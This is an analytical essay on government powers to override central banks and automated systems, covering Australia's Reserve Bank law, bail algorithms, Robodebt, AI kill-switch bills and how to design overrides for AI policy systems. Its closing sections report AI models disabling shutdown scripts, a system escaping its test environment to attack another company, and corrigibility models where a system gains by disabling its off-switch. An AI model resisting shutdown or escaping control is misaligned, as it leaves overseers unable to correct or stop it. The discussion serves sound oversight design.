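Morris adds that higher interest rates help savers and hurt borrowers, and may control inflation by putting some people out of work. In her view, unelected experts can make such choices only if an elected government keeps ultimate control. Supporters of repeal can reply that Parliament already exercises that control by choosing the bank's goals. This reply would be stronger if the bank had a single goal, but Australian law gives the board both price stability and full employment without ranking them,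 so the board has to decide how much unemployment is acceptable to bring inflation down.

This argument justifies a power to change the balance between the two goals more readily than it justifies a power to reverse a quarter-point rise, though Section 11 allows both.

### How the repeal failed

The reviewers had proposed repealing the whole override procedure, but according to a digest by the Parliament of Australia, the bill would have kept it for the policies of the RBA's separate payments board. The bill was dated 29 November 2023 (Senate Economics Legislation Committee, *Introduction*, 2024). In March 2024 the committee's Labor majority recommended that the Senate pass it, while the Coalition and the Greens each wrote a dissenting report asking for section 11 to stay.

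The Coalition and the Greens had almost opposite reasons for keeping the power. The Coalition wanted a safeguard that governments would find very hard to use. The Greens wanted a power to protect borrowers and renters from rate rises they considered unreasonable. In September 2024 they demanded that Chalmers use it to cut rates in return for their votes, but he refused.

Chalmers had first tried to reach agreement with the Coalition. The Citizens Party, a minor party that campaigned to keep section 11, published a letter criticising Chalmers's offer to his Coalition counterpart, Angus Taylor. The party said he had proposed adding a "public interest" requirement so that ministers could use the power only in extreme circumstances.

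Such a limit would have brought the law closer to what its defenders described. Macfarlane and Costello both described an override for extreme circumstances, and Hamilton called it a "break-glass" power. But section 11 requires only a difference of opinion, so a Treasurer who agreed with the Greens could lawfully begin the process of ordering a rate cut when there was no emergency. To prevent this, the clause would have needed to require extreme circumstances explicitly. A public interest test alone would not have been enough, as the British law of 1946 and India's section 7 show.

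The offer did not produce a deal. The Coalition's other main objection was that Chalmers could choose new members for the Monetary Policy Board, and it wanted the law to transfer the existing members automatically. Labor turned to the Greens, and The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure* reports that the two parties reached a deal on the last sitting day of November 2024. The government kept the override and dropped its plan to abolish an old RBA power to direct bank lending. McKim said he was relieved that the Treasurer would "retain the power to cut interest rates", while Taylor called it a "dirty deal".

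Chalmers said the laws would "reinforce the Reserve Bank's independence", according to Capital Brief's *Labor has numbers to pass RBA reforms after Pocock backs plan*. He did not use the power he had agreed to keep. The RBA's board cut interest rates in February 2025 without an order.

### What the 2024 Act changed

Some law firms' summaries of the reforms wrongly report that Parliament repealed the override, perhaps because they rely on the original bill. Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024), as passed, repeals only subsection 11(1), which required the RBA's boards to keep the government informed, and replaces that duty with a new section 11A. The Act's numbering skips item 2 and Part 2 because the deal removed them from the bill.

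| Matter | Law before March 2025 | Bill of 2023 | Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override on monetary policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Override on payments policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RBA power to direct bank lending | Yes | No | Yes |
| Goals for monetary policy | Stable currency, full employment, and prosperity and welfare | Price stability and full employment | Price stability and full employment |
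| Statutory rule that no one may direct members who set interest rates | No | Yes | Yes, "subject to this Act" |

The new rule against directing board members came from the reviewers' effort to strengthen independence, and the deal that defeated their first recommendation kept the override. Morris suspects that the rule may be more symbolic than effective, since an order under section 11 would still prevail. The rule could still matter when there is no such order, because the Act does not allow a Treasurer to tell a member privately how to vote. To overrule the board, the Treasurer would have to follow section 11.

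The deal also explains why the "greatest advantage" test in section 11 doesn't match the Monetary Policy Board's narrower goals. Before 2025, the old board had to meet the same test as ministers. The current Act still applies that test to the payments board.

The original bill would have avoided this problem by keeping the override only for payments policy, where the old test still fits. The government restored the override for monetary policy without updating the test, so in a dispute Parliament could receive two statements about different questions.

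Parliament could fix this by applying the override to disagreements about either price stability and full employment or the bank's new overarching objective of promoting Australians' prosperity and welfare. The first option would limit ministers to correcting the board's judgment about its own goals, while the second would let them put other national interests first. The reviewers recommended reviewing the monetary policy framework every five years, and Hamilton suggested to the committee that a later review could reconsider whether section 11 was needed.

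## What happens when officials can override automated decisions

Examples of officials overriding automated decisions come from courts, police forces and welfare agencies rather than central banks, where committees of people still set interest rates. These overrides involve two different powers. A case override lets an official depart from the automated decision about one person, as when a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing. A system override lets a minister or agency head stop or change the system for everyone.

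Ministers might need the power to reverse a single decision by an AI system that set interest rates, or the power to change the system's method. To reverse a single rate rise sensibly, they would have to assess that decision better than the system had, as a judge must when overriding an automated recommendation. If the method was wrong, reversing one decision would leave the error in place for the next.

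### Judges who depart from bail algorithms

In parts of the United States, an algorithm scores defendants on the risk that they will miss a court date or commit another crime, and recommends whether to release them before trial. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

It is hard to tell whether judges improve on the algorithm, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods for this problem and applied them to bail decisions in a US city. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

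Random overrides do harm whenever the algorithm is usually right. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 cases right and a judge reverses 20 at random. On average, the judge overturns 16 correct decisions and corrects 4 wrong ones, leaving only 68 right. If both kinds of error matter equally, an override helps only where the algorithm is more likely to be wrong than right. An official therefore needs a good reason to distrust the algorithm in the particular case, and general doubts about its accuracy are not enough.

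The successful judges seem to have made better use of information beyond the score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that they were less likely to release defendants with aggravating conditions or charges of violence against an adult. The study covered only 62 judges, about six of whom were successful.

A court system with thousands of cases can at least find out who overrides well. But a finance minister might overrule an interest rate decision once in a career, if ever, so there would be no track record to show voters whether the minister resembled the 10% or the 90%.

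Accuracy also depends on what the algorithm predicts and how much weight it gives to each kind of mistake. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed preliminary data from the first randomised trial of giving judges scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool. The results suggested that the tool's recommendations might be harsher than necessary. If so, a judge who released more people could be correcting the tool's priorities, even without being better at forecasting crime. Ministers might likewise overrule an AI system because they wanted to put more weight on jobs, and testing their inflation forecasts would not assess that choice. As with a central bank, though, it would be better to change the system's goal openly.

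Overrides can also make decisions less fair. Kentucky introduced a bail tool as a reform, but *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts that the tool did not increase releases overall and widened racial disparities. Judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

### Child-welfare staff who caught wrong scores

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better than most of those judges. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores calls to its child-welfare hotline from 1 to 20 by risk to the children. Staff decide which calls to investigate, but need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk ones.

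A technical fault gave the tool some wrong data, including zeros where the county held real records, so staff sometimes saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown, using data on 11,802 referrals.

Staff noticed many of the cases in which the tool had understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The results supported their judgment, as the county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

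Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and still investigated 57% of those it had flagged by mistake.

These results don't contradict the bail study, because the tasks were different. The judges were trying to improve on the forecasts of a working algorithm, while the hotline staff had a tool with the wrong facts and could hear the call and look up the correct records. The staff had also learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well, which matters for any agency that expects people to take over from a machine years after it stopped training them to work without one.

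Officials overseeing an AI policy system would therefore probably be better at catching a faulty inflation figure than at improving on a sound forecast. They would need independent access to the data to do either.

The Allegheny tool displayed a number without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that showing its inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led staff to trust the summary and stop checking the records. Today's AI systems can produce a long justification for a decision and answer questions about it, so evidence from simple scoring tools may be a poor guide to how officials would treat these newer systems.

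### Why other officials defer

Some officials disagree with automated decisions too rarely. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

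This tendency to follow a machine despite evidence against it is called automation bias. According to the research De-Arteaga and colleagues review, it grows when tasks are complex and time is short, and shrinks when people have to answer for their decisions. Researchers have mostly found it in tasks such as flying an aircraft or diagnosing a fault, where someone could in principle find the right answer. In forecasting, people more often reject good advice after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

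Setting interest rates depends on forecasts, so even a good AI policy system would sometimes miss its inflation target. This suggests that ministers might be too eager to override the system after a visible error. In a financial crisis, however, they would face a very complex problem with little time, and the greater danger would be that they defer to the system.

People may also defer to automated recommendations to protect themselves from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that judges can point to the recommendation if someone they release commits a crime. Ministers can already blame an independent central bank for interest rates,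 and they could blame an automated system in a similar way.

Laws that require human oversight often assume that an official will use it well. Green examined 41 policies and guidance documents and sorted them into three groups:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can avoid most of these rules by having an official sign off each decision.
- Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, although studies show that officials often use it badly.
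- Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but do not define it precisely.

The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed the gap left by the first approach. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA, it held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Green concludes that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies require. The Allegheny results show that they sometimes can, given independent information and experience. Green's other criticism is harder to answer. A right to override individual cases can make a faulty system look safe, and it lets the agency and the software's supplier blame junior staff for the harm. People may also check individual decisions without anyone asking whether the agency should use the system at all.

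### How Robodebt worked

That happened in Australia with Robodebt, a scheme that claimed money back from people who had received social security payments. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it automated a public decision on a large scale for four years.

The law based payments on a person's earnings in each fortnight. Robodebt took earnings over a longer period, often a whole year, from tax records and divided them equally among the fortnights. Suppose a student earned 13,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The system would count 500 dollars of earnings in every fortnight, treat the student as having undeclared income while on benefits, and demand repayment unless the student proved otherwise.

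According to an overview by the royal commission that later investigated Robodebt, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The welfare package that included it was expected to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years.

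### Who could have stopped it

The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. Both departments had warnings before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records that a 2014 Human Services analysis found averaging and manual calculation gave different amounts for just over 95% of debts. That year, a lawyer at Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law.

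| When | Who | What they knew or had received | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February and March 2015 | Scott Morrison, social services minister | A briefing that the plan needed new legislation, then a proposal stating that it did not | Took the proposal to a cabinet committee without asking why the position had changed |
| January 2017 | Alan Tudge, human services minister | Widespread reports of wrong debts | Improved the process but kept averaging |
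| January 2017 | Christian Porter, social services minister | That the scheme used averaging | Did not ask to see his department's legal advice |
| April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates agencies but cannot give them orders | Two conflicting legal opinions and a false explanation of the difference | Did not question the legality of averaging in his report |
| From March 2017 | Department of Human Services | A tribunal ruling that averaging was unlawful | Did not appeal and did not change the scheme |
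| August 2018 | Department of Social Services | Draft advice from an outside law firm that averaging was not permissible | Never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Department of Human Services | Advice from government lawyers that a woman challenging her debt had a good case | Took five months to brief the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser |
| October and November 2019 | Stuart Robert, government services minister | The Solicitor-General's opinion that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Ordered the department to stop |

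The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. By July, Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor.

### Why it ran for years

The people in charge knew, or could easily have found out, that averaging produced wrong answers. They kept going mostly for reasons other than deference to a machine, and the powers to override individual cases helped them do so.

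Correcting individual cases became a way for the department to protect the system. Several people who appealed wrong debts to a tribunal won because averaging alone did not prove that they owed anything. The department then obtained better evidence for those cases and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people could not easily rely on them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, the department recalculated it within days. The commission found that the department was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging.

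The government also made changes that looked like a system override but did not fix the main fault. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department paused the online system in January 2017 while it worked on the problems people had using it. Tudge then added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. This did not help because the staff who carried out that step worked under the same faulty rule. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging for roughly 52% to 66% of debts.

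Officials often withheld crucial information from those who might have intervened. The 2015 proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging, and stated falsely that the way the department assessed income would not change. In 2017 Social Services first gave the Ombudsman only a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, it handed over the 2014 opinion with an untrue account of how the scheme had changed since. Because officials had misled the Ombudsman, his inspection did more harm than having no inspection, since ministers could answer critics by citing his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

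The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the royal commission. In March 2026 it found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 during preparation of the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. In a statement that month, Morrison said it had also cleared him of the royal commission's allegation that he misled cabinet.

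The government's reliance on the savings and staff's fear of giving their superiors bad news also mattered. Tudge believed he had to carry out what cabinet had decided. The royal commission accepted this but pointed out that he could still have investigated the problems and raised them with a more senior minister. Whenever a budget depends on an automated system's results, that can make officials similarly reluctant to override it.

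### How it ended

The Solicitor-General delivered his opinion on 24 September 2019, and the department took five weeks to tell Robert. Ten days later, on 8 November, Robert met the department's head and ordered the department to stop using averaged tax data. He did not need a new law or a finding of extreme circumstances, and any of his predecessors could have asked cabinet to reconsider the scheme.

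The government eventually repaid 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of 1.751 billion dollars, but this could not undo the distress.

The ministers responsible for Robodebt had a much simpler override than those in central bank law, but for years they did not use it. A finance minister who dislikes an interest rate knows what the rate is and can hear the arguments against it. Robodebt's method was difficult to see from outside, and even people who received debt notices could not work out how the department had calculated their debts. For that reason, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated government decisions available to independent experts, and considering giving a body the power to audit such systems.

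### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers overrides of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the systems safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

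None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the law that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* states that one reason for the delay was to have technical standards and guidelines ready before companies had to comply.

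Article 14 addresses overseers' deference to a system more directly than it addresses bad overrides. It covers the risk of relying too much on the system and requires that overseers be able to reject its output, but it does not require anyone to measure whether their rejections improve decisions. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues were free to disagree with the system and made worse decisions when they did.

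Article 14 gives overseers the power to stop a system, but the organisation using the system chooses the overseers. Robodebt shows how this limits the power, because the Australian department using that system wanted the scheme to continue.

An AI version of Robodebt would probably count as high-risk in the EU, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to reduce or reclaim benefits. The original might fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Monetary policy is not on the list, so a European central bank would not have to comply with Article 14 merely because it let an AI system set its interest rate.

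## Designing an override for an AI policy system

Central bank laws specify who may overrule a committee, on what grounds and for how long. Some of these rules would also work for an AI policy system, meaning one that sets a public policy instrument or whose output officials routinely adopt. Others depend on committee members being people who meet eight times a year and can resign.

### How much AI systems decide today

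Albania has gone furthest in name. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as minister responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and works. "Minister Diella" presented a new system of centralised purchasing on 17 November 2026, according to the headline of Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

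Rama described a more modest role at the launch. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account, states that technology supports every step while people make the decisions. Diella will hold a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to collect paperwork. Rama also wants Diella to oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and bid evaluation, but said it was still being prepared for that work.

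It is unclear when AI will start being used in procurement. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026) reports that the economy minister promised it "within the autumn", while the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* gives her target as autumn of the following year.

AI is further from deciding interest rates. *FOMC In Silico* (2025), by the economists Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair, describes a research simulation in which AI agents played the members of the Fed's rate-setting committee and debated its July 2025 decision. The simulated members disagreed more under political pressure. Michele Bullock said in September 2025 that the Reserve Bank of Australia did not use AI to set monetary policy.

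An AI system can in effect make a decision even if an official has to sign it. If Diella ranked five bids and an official always approved the first, Diella would be choosing the winner. It could also influence the result before bids arrive, by setting a price ceiling so low that it drives bidders away. A law could therefore apply its override rules to any system whose recommendations officials adopt unchanged in at least, say, 95% of cases. An agency could evade that test by rejecting a few trivial recommendations, so an auditor should check the adoption rate separately for the highest-value decisions.

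### What the law delegates

Suppose a country lets an AI system set the charges that drivers pay in 100 zones of its capital. The system reviews each charge every 15 minutes, making nearly 10,000 decisions a day. Its goal is to keep traffic moving at the lowest cost to drivers.

The law should first set limits that apply even when nobody is monitoring the system, such as a maximum charge of £15. An AI system that set interest rates might be allowed to move them by up to half a percentage point but have to refer any larger change to a committee.

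An AI system's goal needs to be more precise than a central bank's remit. A committee can read "price stability and full employment" and argue about the balance, but somebody has to tell an AI system how to trade one against the other. In the Lohmann example, the bank and the government preferred different policies only because they put different weights on lost output. If ministers do not choose that weight, the supplier's engineers will, perhaps without realising they have made a political decision.

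Software updates raise a similar problem, because a new version may respond differently to the same data even if nobody has changed the remit. The law could treat each new version like a new appointee and require tests and public notice before it goes into use.

### How bad things must be

The most active debate about triggers concerns a different power, the US government's power to stop AI models built by private companies. None of the proposals is law.

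The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after an incident. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act on a risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). That summary describes the July version of the bill, which its sponsor has since revised. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the terms of a draft that the AI company Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

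| Proposal | Threshold | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has occurred: unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, or loss of control | Homeland Security Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from listed causes | Commerce Secretary |
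| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency power | "Serious and immediate danger" | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | None, because a model needs approval before release | Regulator in the Commerce Department |

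The quotation comes from a sponsor's statement in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft have almost the same numbers but differ on when the government must justify stopping a model. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary can suspend a model first and must justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks for one. Anthropic's draft requires the government to win in court before it can stop a model. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe the department no deference and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Anthropic has said it will rewrite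 the draft's wording on state laws and, according to Hashim, has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

One reason to make the government prove its case comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models after a report that one model's safeguards could be bypassed. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the response heavy-handed and criticised the lack of due process for the company. It wanted Congress to fix this with legislation, so that officials would not have to improvise with powers designed for something else.

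These thresholds are far too high for a policy system. Robodebt would probably have met none of the first three, even if it had run on an advanced AI model. The department intended to use averaging, and the harm built up over four years without a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. An interest rate half a point too high for a year could put thousands of people out of work without damaging any property.

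A government that stops its own system also takes nothing from a private company beyond what the contract allows. The main reason for caution is that ministers may want cheap loans, or free roads, before an election, which is also the reason for central bank independence.

This suggests two triggers. Pausing the system should be easy, because the decision then passes to the fallback (the people, rule or simpler system that takes over) and ministers don't choose the result. Reasonable suspicion of bad data or a breach of the remit could be enough. It should be hard for ministers to set a value themselves, because that gives them back the control that the law took away.

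The distinction fails if ministers can predict what the fallback will do. If the fallback holds the last interest rate, a minister who sees a rise coming can prevent it with a pause. A fallback for interest rates therefore must be a committee that is free to raise them.

### What the overrider can see

An official who sees only what the system displays will share its errors, so overseers need independent sources of information, as Allegheny's hotline staff had. A controller of road charges would need police reports and some traffic counts that do not pass through the AI system. A minister overseeing an AI rate-setter would need inflation data directly from the statistics office and a second forecast.

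Spending five minutes checking each of 10,000 decisions a day would take 833 hours, or more than 100 people working full days. One person could instead check 100 decisions chosen at random each day. If 5% of all decisions were wrong, that sample would almost certainly contain at least one bad decision. If 1% were wrong, it would contain one on about 63% of days, so the reviewer would probably find the fault within two or three days.

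Random checks find common errors but often miss ones that occur only in a flood or a bank run, so the controller also needs to be able to act on warnings from outside.

### Who may act, and how to prove it

The British Treasury can take a day to draft an order because the next interest rate decision is usually weeks away. A road-charging system makes about seven decisions a minute, so a controller on duty at all hours should have the power to pause it, while the minister keeps the power to set charges.

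In a central bank, people who know the minister and the governor would notice a false order, but an AI system needs another way to detect one. Criminals can imitate a minister's voice, and a system that reads documents might mistake a sentence hidden in a supplier's bid for a real instruction. The system could also wrongly reject a genuine order as fake and carry on.

The safest arrangement requires no judgement from the AI system. A separate, simple program controlled by officials sits between the system and the road signs, and passes on charges from either the system or the fallback. Officials can then cut the system off without its cooperation, just as a central bank's staff could carry out a lawful direction whatever the governor thought of it.

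One person should be able to order a pause, because a mistaken pause does limited harm. An order that sets a value should need two officials, who confirm it by contacting the minister themselves. Someone should then check that the order worked. The Kill Switch Act requires the company to confirm that it has carried out an order and the department to verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's records.

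### Steps short of shutdown

| Step | What the overrider decides | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause part of the system | Which zones or functions to stop | A local fault | The same fault may exist elsewhere |
| Return to an earlier version | Which version to use | A bad update | Useless if the data are wrong |
| Move to the fallback | Only that the system must stop | An unexplained fault | The fallback may perform worse |
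| Set a value | The charge or interest rate | An emergency, or a clear mistake with a known remedy | Ministers can use it for votes |
| Change the goal | What the system should aim for | The system works but has the wrong priorities | The effects are hard to predict |

The Kill Switch Act directs the department to consider requiring several of these steps, including slowing a model down, disabling one capability and switching to a backup or earlier version. The department must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure, which matters if a hospital or power company depends on the model.

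A government can limit an override to certain users or zones only if engineers have built the system to allow it. The export controls of June 2026 restricted access to the two Anthropic models only for foreign nationals. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users until the government lifted the controls later that month. A law that allows ministers to pause one zone should require the operator to show in advance that it can pause that zone alone.

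Changing the goal, as New Zealand's law allows for its central bank, may be riskier with an AI system than setting a value, even though it looks gentler. A committee told to give more weight to jobs will understand which measures the government did not intend. But a road-charging system given the goal of cutting pollution might price every van out of the centre, including those that supply the hospitals. The operator should test a new goal on past data before the system acts on it.

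### Reasons without a resignation

An AI system can't resign in protest, so an override would lack the deterrent that Canada relies on. Ministers could overrule the system repeatedly without the embarrassment of losing a governor. The system also couldn't give a lecture like Viral Acharya's or record a vote against the government's request in published minutes.

Today's AI systems can write an objection on demand, and it might be a good one. But the supplier that trained the system and the operator that wrote its instructions could each change how forcefully it objects. Even a persuasive objection would not show that the stated reasons had produced the system's decision.

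Somebody independent should have the job of objecting to an override. A small review panel could write a statement like the one Australia's central bank board must give the Treasurer when they disagree on policy. The panel would need access to the system's inputs and records, and the right to publish. Ministers would publish the override order, their reasons and the panel's opinion together.

A government cannot publish a reason for each of 10,000 decisions a day. A three-month British order would cover two interest rate decisions, which Parliament could debate one at a time. A three-month order to the road-charging system would cover about 900,000 decisions. It would work like a new regulation, so the government should publish it in that form, with the rule it applies and the people it affects.

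### When an order ends

Comparing the 900,000 decisions with two interest rate decisions by number alone exaggerates the difference, because a single change in Bank Rate affects nearly every borrower. But a limit designed for slow decisions can still be much too generous for fast ones. Interest rates take effect slowly, which is a reason for longer orders. Drivers respond to a new charge the same day, so a minister can learn within two weeks whether it works.

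Automatic return of control suits the Bank of England, because nobody needs to check that its Monetary Policy Committee is safe before it resumes setting policy. It works less well for an AI system that officials stopped because it was faulty, since the system could regain control before anyone had found the fault.

When an override order lapses, control shouldn't stay with ministers. The fallback should take over, and an independent panel should decide when the AI system may resume. The panel could return control at once if ministers had overruled a sound system because they had different priorities, but a faulty system would have to pass a test first.

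Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order. A company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the department has not answered after five days. For a policy system, an unanswered request should go to parliament instead of failing.

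### Keeping the fallback ready

An override's usefulness depends on what replaces the system. If the fallback would cause chaos, ministers will tolerate a great deal before using the override. In Lohmann's terms, a bad fallback raises the penalty for an override, so the system can drift further from what ministers want before they step in.

For interest rates, the fallback could be a committee of five that meets before every decision and writes down the rate it would choose before seeing the system's. This would keep its members in practice at little expense. It would also record how often the committee and the system disagreed and whose choice turned out better, which would help a minister decide whether to trust the system.

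Nobody could set charges for 100 zones by hand every 15 minutes, so the fallback would have to be a published timetable of charges, with staff who know how to switch to it. The operator should use the timetable on a few ordinary days each year, at short notice. Traffic would be worse on those days, which would tempt managers to cancel the exercise, so the law should not let them choose the dates.

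A government needs the fallback even if it never intends to use its override. In June 2026 users lost two AI models because of a US order that had nothing to do with their conduct. A country that ran its procurement or road charges on an American model could lose the system overnight, and its ministers would have no say.

### Why a system might let itself be stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, analyses when an AI system would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In the model, the system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The system is uncertain how good the action is for that person.

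Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The expected value is 8 − 4 = 4 if the system acts and 0 if it switches itself off. A person who always judges correctly would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to that person would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

If the person errs 30% of the time, the good action goes ahead in 70% of cases and contributes 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6. The bad one goes ahead in 30% of cases and subtracts 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.2. Deferring is then worth 4.4, slightly more than acting without asking. The two options are worth the same when the person errs one time in three. At an error rate of 40%, deferring is worth only 3.2, and the system does better to act without asking.

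| Person's error rate | Value of deferring if the action is good with probability 0.8 | Value of deferring if the probability is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 8.45 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 6.35 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| **Value of acting at once** | **4.0** | **8.5** |

The more confident the system is, the less often a person can err if the system is to defer to them. At 95% confidence, it should defer only to someone who errs less than about 9.5% of the time, and if it is certain, it has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake.

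That is reassuring only if the confidence is justified. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 but the system estimates it at 0.95, and the person errs 20% of the time. The system calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 7.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 4 and deferring 5.6. Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which shows that a system with mistaken assumptions about what people want may ignore a shutdown command it should follow.

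The same calculation applies to the people who design the override. A minister who decided at random would err half the time, and deferring to that minister would be worth 2, half the value of leaving the system alone. The record of the bail judges makes this a real possibility. This is a reason to use the override sparingly on single decisions, but not to let the system decide when to obey, because its estimate of its own reliability may be wrong.

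### Why it might not

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, deals with a system that pursues a fixed goal and has no uncertainty about it. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, even when its goal gives it a reason to resist.

For example, suppose a system earns 100 points if it runs normally and none if officials stop it, and there is a 20% chance that they will. Its expected score is 80, so it would gain 20 points by disabling the override. Its designers could award 120 points for being stopped, but then it would do best by provoking an override. If they award exactly 100, it has no reason to disable the override or to trigger it.

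Soares and his co-authors found that making a system indifferent to whether its switch is used was not enough, because the system would have no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any new system it helped create. They left the problem open.

Current AI models are more than simple calculators of points, but they can still interfere with a shutdown. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that several models sometimes disabled a script that would have stopped them before they finished a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explained the behaviour. A minister whose order failed would have the same problem whatever the cause. Roll Call reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment during an evaluation of its hacking ability and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Although the system was not refusing to stop,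 the incident shows why an override should not rely on software barriers that the system can reach.

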